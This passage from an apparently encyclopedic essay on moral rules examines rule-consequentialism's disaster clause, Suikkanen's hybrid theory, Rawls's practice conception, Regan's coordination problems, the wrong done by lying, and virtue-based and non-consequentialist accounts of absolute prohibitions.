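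Hooker's argument also has less force for anyone who distrusts ordinary moral convictions. Smart thought that some of them were superstitious, confused or bad, and refused to treat them as evidence for a theory. Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, a forthcoming handbook chapter, considers several other arguments for the theory, including Berkeley's argument from divine command and another based on the view that morality is a social practice whose purpose is to produce good consequences. Susan Wolf has argued that people can accept this purpose for the practice without making it the purpose of their own lives, much as a referee can apply the rules of a game without asking whether each decision makes the game more enjoyable. Hooker finds this view of morality attractive, but argues that it too needs support from reflective equilibrium.

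Rajczi thinks that Hooker defeats the usual form of the objection but not a stronger one about moral reasons. When rule-consequentialists choose a code, they treat more well-being as better than less. If the goodness of an outcome gives people a moral reason to bring it about, then the judge seems to have most moral reason to convict the innocent person, even though doing so is wrong under the theory. Rule-consequentialists can reply that other moral reasons outweigh this one, but they then have to explain where those reasons come from. Rajczi concludes that the problem is a real but not fatal weakness, to be weighed against the weaknesses of rival theories.

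### Breaking rules to prevent disaster

Rule-consequentialists can soften Smart's objection by arguing that the best code is flexible. Hooker argues that it would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, and that this rule would override the others when they conflict. A person hiding a refugee should therefore lie to a killer at the door. The theory still differs from act-consequentialism, because a slightly better result does not justify breaking a rule.

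How much harm counts as a disaster depends on which rule a person would have to break to prevent it. According to Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, Hooker thinks a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but only a larger one can justify stealing, and only a much larger one can justify seriously injuring innocent people. The clause therefore does not permit the judge to convict an innocent person whenever a riot threatens, but it might if the riot would kill thousands. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's ideal code and the sacrifice problem*, discusses how far Hooker's theory can avoid demanding sacrifices of this kind.

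The clause also needs a limit on how much people must sacrifice. Driver imagines that Molly could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her entire fortune to charity. This seems to count as preventing a disaster, but Hooker requires only that a person's sacrifices be significant in total over her whole life, because a more demanding rule would be too hard to teach. So Molly can apparently keep much of her money. Driver doubts that this fits the conviction that people should sometimes give up their own projects for a greater good.

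The clause has a great advantage over listed exceptions in unforeseen cases, because it depends on how much harm is at stake and not on what kind of situation has arisen. Nobody has to have thought of the situation beforehand, so the clause can correct the worst failures of a brittle rule. But it can't help someone who doesn't notice that anything is wrong, and it does nothing to prevent moderate losses, however unusual the case. If breaking a promise in some strange situation would do a fair amount of good, the person who made it still has to keep it unless keeping it would be disastrous.

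The disaster clause brings back case-by-case judgement, since the person must decide whether a disaster is likely, whether breaking the rule would prevent it, and whether it is serious enough to override this particular rule. Woodard illustrates this with a series of cases in which someone could prevent a harm by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday. The harm is tiny in the first case and grows until it is a disaster. It would be strange if the person had one kind of reason to prevent the harm just below the threshold and another kind just above it. Woodard proposes that she has the same reason throughout, and that the clause only marks the point at which it outweighs the promise. On that reading, the clause records the result of weighing reasons and doesn't replace the weighing. The threshold may also be indeterminate.

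A high threshold still makes this judgement safer than ordinary calculation. Suppose someone overestimates the good of breaking a promise by up to 30 units. If she breaks promises whenever she expects any net benefit, some of her breaches will do nearly 30 units of harm. If she waits until she expects a benefit of 100, every breach will do at least 70 units of good. Schauer's presumptive rules protect against bias in much the same way. But if she knows for certain that the benefit is 60, Schauer's extra weight for the rule is a mistake, while Hooker says that breaking the promise would be wrong.

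The threshold does not protect against large mistakes. The man who flooded a farm to save a town that was never in danger expected to prevent a disaster, so he would have thought the clause applied. People who fear a catastrophe may be especially likely to misjudge it. But rule-consequentialists also choose the wording of the clause by its consequences, so they could require clear evidence of the disaster. If people would still misuse the clause badly, the best code would contain a narrower one.

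### When other people ignore the code

A code chosen for a world in which 90 per cent of people accept it may work badly in the real one. Signed error reports, for example, work badly in a hospital whose managers punish the nurses who file them. Suikkanen (2024), in *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, calls this the ideal-world objection and quotes a case of Hooker's. Ten people have fallen off a ship, and each of the ten people on deck could easily throw one lifejacket. If everyone accepted the best code, each would throw one and all ten people in the water would live. But nine of the people on deck do nothing, so if the tenth throws only one lifejacket, nine people will drown. In this case, the disaster clause requires the tenth person to throw more.

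The clause helps less when following the code merely wastes an opportunity. In Suikkanen's fishing village, everyone uses small nets because there would soon be no fish if they all changed to trawlers. One person could use a trawler now without endangering the stock, and spend the extra income on the village. The best code seems to forbid this, though there is no disaster to prevent. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that the code would tell people not to make sacrifices that do no good. That would probably allow the trawler, but not if fishing with a small net did a little good, even if the extra income would do more.

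### A hybrid of the two theories

In *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, Suikkanen responds to these objections with a hybrid of act- and rule-consequentialism. On this view, the right act is the one with the best outcome, as act-consequentialists say, but the outcome includes the value, for the agent, of having acted from a virtue. The best code determines what the virtues are. A trait such as trustworthiness counts as a virtue if it would do good in a society where others had it too and is also desirable in the world as it is.

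Suppose a father has promised to take his two children to the park, which would produce 20 units of well-being. Taking the neighbours' three children instead would produce 24. If acting from trustworthiness is worth 10 units to him, keeping the promise is better, since it produces 30 units in total. He should still break it to prevent 50 units of harm, so the hybrid needs no separate disaster clause. The person on the ship should keep throwing lifejackets, because the value of having done her share is tiny compared with nine lives.

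The hybrid is an answer to Smart because the promise-keeper's reason is the value of acting from a virtue, not reverence for a rule. If that value is close to zero, the theory becomes act-consequentialism, and if it is enormous, the theory nearly always gives the same verdicts as the best code. To forbid a surgeon to kill an orphan whose organs would save five patients, Suikkanen has to suppose that refusing to kill is worth more to the surgeon than the extra lives. Suikkanen accepts that the theory leaves these values open and proposes to settle them by reflective equilibrium, so the theory fits people's convictions about such cases partly because those convictions help to set the values.

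The hybrid also changes the ideal standard instead of explaining why anyone should follow a rule that departs from it. When the father keeps his promise, he does what the enlarged standard ranks highest. He should break a promise whenever that would be better even after he counts the value of trustworthiness. Comparing a virtue with other people's welfare is at least as hard as comparing amounts of welfare, and a father who would rather stay at home can get it wrong. So he may still need a simple rule about promises, and he may still face a case where he can see that the rule is mistaken.

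## Accounts on which moral rules are not approximations

Many philosophers think some moral rules would matter however well people could calculate. If moral rules are shortcuts, by contrast, people who could judge every case perfectly would have no use for them. *Bounded Morality* treats even ethical theories as "predictable consequences of bounded computation".

### Promises and the rules of baseball

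In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted two ways of thinking about rules. On the "summary" conception, people decide many similar cases by asking what would do the most good, and a rule records what they decided. Rawls's example is a rule against telling fatally ill patients what is wrong with them. A dying patient could ask about her illness and get a false answer whether or not anyone had made such a rule. Anyone may reconsider such a rule when it seems not to fit a case.

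On the "practice" conception, rules define an activity, and some acts exist only within it. Without the rules of baseball, a person could still slide into a bag but could not steal a base. Rawls thought promising was similar. The words "I promise" commit a speaker to nothing unless people already understand that those who say them must do as they said. The rule that people should keep their promises therefore can't summarise earlier discoveries that keeping them worked well, because there were no promises to keep before the rule existed.

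The practice also limits how a person can defend breaking a promise. If a batter asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time, people will assume he is joking. Similarly, Rawls thinks that someone who defends breaking a promise only by saying it was best on the whole has misunderstood what a promise is. She may use the excuses that the practice allows, including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. But she can't reopen the question of what would be best on the whole, because people make promises to settle that question in advance.

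Rawls was defending utilitarianism, and he thought people could still use utilitarian arguments to decide which practices to have. He treated punishment in the same way. A judge sends a man to prison because he robbed a bank, while a legislature sets up prisons to protect people. Critics who say that utilitarians would hang an innocent man to stop a crime wave therefore have to show that society would gain from giving officials the power to do so. Rawls called an imaginary institution with this power "telishment" and thought it would be very dangerous, partly because nobody could tell whether a convicted man was guilty.

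Someone who thinks moral rules are approximations can accept most of this. People can still compare versions of the practice of promising by the ideal standard, even though the rule about promises does not approximate answers that existed before it. One version might excuse only people who fall ill, and another might excuse anyone whose plans have changed. Each will require some people to keep promises when doing so does no good, and will excuse others who should have kept theirs.

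The comparison with baseball is also limited because people can break promises, whereas nothing a batter does would count as taking a fourth strike. Someone who understands the practice of promising can still ask why she should do what it requires in a particular case. Rawls argues that the practice should have no exception for secret promises, such as one that only a son knows he made to his dying father. Like the similar argument about the best code, this does not answer Smart's question about a single secret breach.

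Rawls himself thought practices define relatively few of the acts in moral life, and that his account suited law better. People could kill and deceive one another before anyone forbade it, so "do not kill" and "do not lie" may be approximations even if "keep your promises" is not.

### Two people who cannot rely on each other

In 1967 the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that people who always did whatever would have the best results could not trust one another's word. *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, starts the argument from the premise that truthfulness is valuable only because listeners expect the truth. An act-utilitarian, who tells the truth only when doing so has the best results, therefore has a reason to tell it only if the listener expects it. But a listener who knows this should expect the truth only if the speaker has a reason to tell it, so the reason and the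 expectation depend on each other. Someone who tells the truth because it is a rule avoids this circle, since listeners can believe him without first working out what he thinks they expect.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan gives a simpler example of the difficulty. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The table shows the total value of each outcome.

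| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof each do best by doing whatever the other does. So if neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, yet together they get 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both pushed. This can happen even if both know exactly what the buttons do and want the same result.

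A rule that both people know, "push your button", can solve the problem even if neither is sure that the other will follow it. If p is the chance that Poof will push, the expected value is 10p if Whiff pushes and 6(1 − p) if he does not. Whiff should therefore push if p is above 37.5 per cent. If people follow the rule nine times out of ten, the expected value is 9 if he pushes and 0.6 if he does not.

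Whiff and Poof might instead agree to push. Regan argues that an agreement need not help, because if Poof is going to ignore it, Whiff does best to ignore it too. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought an act-utilitarian about to collide with someone on a pavement could call out "Go to your left!" Regan replies that this works because people already use speech to communicate. If they did not, the other person would have more reason to think the caller was exercising his voice.

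Regan also thinks Hodgson claimed too much. Act-utilitarians may be able to use agreements if people around them generally keep theirs, because each kept agreement can then help maintain the expectation that others will be kept. If people generally ignore agreements, keeping one achieves little. Act-utilitarianism is consistent with either pattern, so it doesn't guarantee the better one.

Hodgson made a similar argument about a ruler whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian. Suppose there will be ten opportunities to commit a crime. Punishing the tenth crime would deter nobody, so the ruler will not punish it. Punishing the ninth could deter only the tenth, but everyone already knows that the tenth will go unpunished. The same reasoning applies back to the first, so the ruler will punish none of them. Regan points out that this assumes potential criminals would go on expecting no punishment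 even after seeing a crime punished. If they would, punishment would be pointless and the ruler would be right not to use it. If they would change their minds, punishing the first crime might deter the second.

The need for coordination gives defenders of approximation another argument for rules, since the rule in the button example brings people 4 units closer to the best result. But they have to give up the idea that rules are useful only because people are biased or bad at calculating. They also have to consider how a rule works among many people, because one person's faultless judgement may not be enough.

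Coordination gives an individual less reason to obey a rule than it may seem to. If Whiff knows that Poof will not push, following the rule and pushing produces 0 instead of 6. If he knows that Poof will push, pushing is already the best thing he can do. The rule is valuable because it makes people predictable, but that doesn't give the nurse who knows her patient a reason to choose a worse action. A poor rule can also be stable. If both men had grown up with the rule "never push", neither could improve the result by breaking it alone, and they would keep getting 6.

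The same problem can arise for one person. In an example from the philosopher Douglas Portmore, a driver behind a slow truck should accelerate only if she is also going to change lanes. A person unsure what she will do next may need a settled rule partly so that she can rely on herself.

In Regan's own solution, each person should find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave, instead of following fixed rules. Whiff and Poof would both push if they could identify each other as co-operators. But thousands of drivers cannot identify co-operators and work out the best plan at every junction, so even people who accept Regan's theory would need simple rules of the road.

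### What a lie does to the person deceived

Deontologists object that average outcomes are the wrong kind of explanation for many moral rules. Suppose Ana asks her sister whether their mother's test results have arrived. They have, but her sister says no to spare Ana a miserable weekend. When Ana finds out, she complains that her sister had no right to decide what she should know.

The approximation argument explains the rule against lying by the harm people do when they trust themselves to choose which lies to tell. That may be true, but the harm comes mostly from other lies, so it does not explain why Ana's sister owes an apology to Ana in particular. And if her sister were an excellent judge whose lies always turned out well, the explanation would no longer apply to her, but Ana would have much the same complaint.

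Defenders of approximation could count being deceived as a bad result in itself, so that their explanation would again include Ana. But then it would be right to tell one lie to prevent two equally bad ones. Many deontologists deny this, just as they deny that a surgeon may kill one patient to prevent several killings.

Another reply is about where Ana's conviction comes from. If a rule against lying is useful, parents have good reason to teach children to feel guilty towards the person they deceive. A child who felt only that she had departed from a sensible policy would probably lie more often. Hare wanted upbringing to produce such feelings. The conviction that a lie wrongs its victim, whatever lies do on average, may therefore be how a useful rule feels to someone who has learned it well. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Deontology for Consequentialists* suggested that deontologists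 take "cached rules" that usually work and turn them into axioms, without claiming that they do so consciously.

It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because both predict much the same behaviour. Henry Sidgwick resigned a Cambridge fellowship over its religious tests, and the philosopher Alan Donagan argued that Sidgwick's reasoning about the decision was not utilitarian. *Sidgwick and Commonsense Morality* replies that Sidgwick's utilitarianism encouraged people to think in non-utilitarian terms, and that his choice seems to have worked out well by utilitarian standards.

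Thought experiments about harmless lies do not help much either, since a person trained to dislike lying would dislike it even where it did no harm. It would be more informative to study practices that are useful but lack consent, and practices that are harmful but have it. Suppose doctors secretly gave patients placebos that reliably helped them, and everyone eventually learned how well this worked. If people gradually stopped feeling wronged, that would suggest the feeling had depended on whether the practice was useful. If they still felt wronged generations later, while people who had agreed to a ruinous game of bluff did not, the lack of consent would be a better explanation.

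Even this evidence would show only where the feeling comes from. People probably learned arithmetic because it was useful, but that does not make arithmetic false. The belief that welfare matters may also have spread because it was useful, so a consequentialist can't dismiss Ana's conviction on this ground alone. The reply does show that the strength of her conviction does not refute the approximation argument, but deontologists still have the simpler explanation of why her sister should apologise to her.

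### Acts that a good person would not consider

Virtue ethicists can also defend rules without exceptions. In "Modern Moral Philosophy", Elizabeth Anscombe called for an ethics that would use the language of virtue to prohibit some kinds of act absolutely. *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, by Jeremy Reid, tries to provide one. Reid argues that nobody can perform certain acts virtuously, because those acts either have an aim that no good person would have or are reliably bad ways of achieving anything good. Torture, for example, involves intending another person's agony.

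Reid's test for such acts is whether we need to know why someone did them before we condemn them. We condemn genocide or child abuse without waiting for an explanation, but if we hear that forty people have died in an attack on a village, it matters whether anyone could have avoided the deaths. Reid finds the same idea in Cicero, who thought that a wise man would refuse to do some things even to save his country. Other prohibitions come from people's roles. A doctor, for example, should not even consider whether her patient's organs would do more good in someone else.

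The philosopher Peter Geach thought Aristotelians had not answered an obvious objection. If a terrible act would prevent a disaster, someone who refuses to commit it seems to care more about her own character than about the victims. Reid replies that ethics should concern the world we live in, where rape, for example, never prevents genocide. Reid says such acts are impermissible because of how the world works, not as a matter of logic.

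A defender of approximation could say almost the same thing in Heiner's terms: real exceptions hardly ever occur and mistaken ones do enormous harm, so people should make none. Reid also cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister's observation that people who do great evil often believe it is necessary for some good end, which is another reason to distrust anyone who claims an exception.

Reid thinks that even a fully virtuous person, who does not need rules to protect against her own bad judgement, follows some absolute rules. Chappell adds that atrocities never occur to a virtuous person as options, so she does not weigh them up and reject them. Chappell's example of someone who kept a rule despite terrible consequences for himself is the Roman general Regulus. The Carthaginians sent him to Rome with a proposed treaty, after making him swear to persuade the Senate to accept it or return to die.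 He did not try to persuade the Senate, and he went back to face death by torture. Chappell points out that most commentators have admired Regulus as a free man whom threats could not move, though his choice could look like rule worship.

The approximation argument can justify becoming the sort of person who would keep such an oath, but it implies that his return was a loss accepted for the sake of a good policy. His admirers think the return itself was noble. Williams makes a similar complaint about treating loyalty as a device.

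### Rules that serve no further purpose

Some disagreements about moral rules arise because people are discussing different things. In *Three Concepts of Rules*, Michael Moore distinguishes the rules that people make and use from moral rules that are simply true, which he calls "real rules". He places promises and the commands of legitimate authorities in a third group.

| | Social rules | Real moral rules | Authoritative rules |
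|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule exists | When people treat it as a reason to act | When it is true | When someone with the power to create it does so |
| What it is for | The rule-maker's purpose | No further purpose, because following it is right in itself | A purpose or value |
| Can it have exceptions that nobody has stated? | No | Yes, perhaps a great many | No |
| Can it be over-inclusive? | Yes, inevitably | No | Yes |

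A real rule is never over-inclusive because it contains an exception for every case in which following it would be wrong. It is a truth about which acts are right, whether or not people can use it to make decisions. Moore thinks that when philosophers argue about whether someone may kill one innocent person to prevent more killings, they are arguing about real rules. A description of how people use social rules could not settle that question.

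Schauer says he doesn't dispute this, because he is discussing only rules that have a justification behind them. His account therefore doesn't imply that every moral rule is an approximation. Someone can accept what he says about age limits and still believe that there is a rule against lying that isn't an approximation.

The words "do not lie" can express either a social rule or a real rule. If the social rule forbids lying to a killer about a hidden refugee, it is over-inclusive. If there is a real rule against lying, and this lie is right, the real rule never forbade it. But nobody can teach or remember a rule with unlimited unstated exceptions, so people who believe in real rules still need short ones to act on, and these will sometimes conflict with the real ones.

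### Approximating an ideal that is not about consequences

In Schauer's example, the principle is that torturing anyone except a torturer is wrong in itself. A ban on all torture can approximate this principle. Suppose that officials free to act on the principle would torture 100 people a year, 30 of them wrongly identified as torturers, and that under a complete ban they would secretly torture 8, including 3 who are not torturers. The ban would reduce violations from 30 to 3. Someone who accepts the principle can support the ban for this reason without considering its effects on welfare, so the approximation argument does not depend on consequentialism.

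The ban in this example also creates no conflict for the officials, because the principle permits them to torture torturers but does not require it. A conflict can arise when the ideal requires something that the rule forbids. Suppose a hospital lets only senior doctors tell patients their diagnoses, because junior doctors too often get them wrong. A junior doctor who is certain of a diagnosis may believe that she owes a frightened patient a truthful answer. She then faces the same kind of problem as the nurse who needs a signature, although her duty does not depend on which answer would do the most good.

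The ideal can also be a virtuous person's judgement, or an agreement among the people affected. Reid recommends that people who are not fully virtuous usually defer to established rules. Reid also quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's warning that anyone who departs from a generally valid rule needs to be very sure she is not engaging in "special pleading".

A non-consequentialist ideal can restrict which rules people may use to approximate it. They may use a rule to reduce violations of the ideal, but not if following the rule would require them to violate it themselves. Legislators who ban torture do not wrong anyone by passing the ban. But under the law against carrying undeclared cash, a court may have to punish a traveller whom it knows to be honest. A consequentialist could accept this if the law did enough good overall. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to punish people who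 have done nothing wrong could not accept it, even if the law reduced the total number of such punishments.
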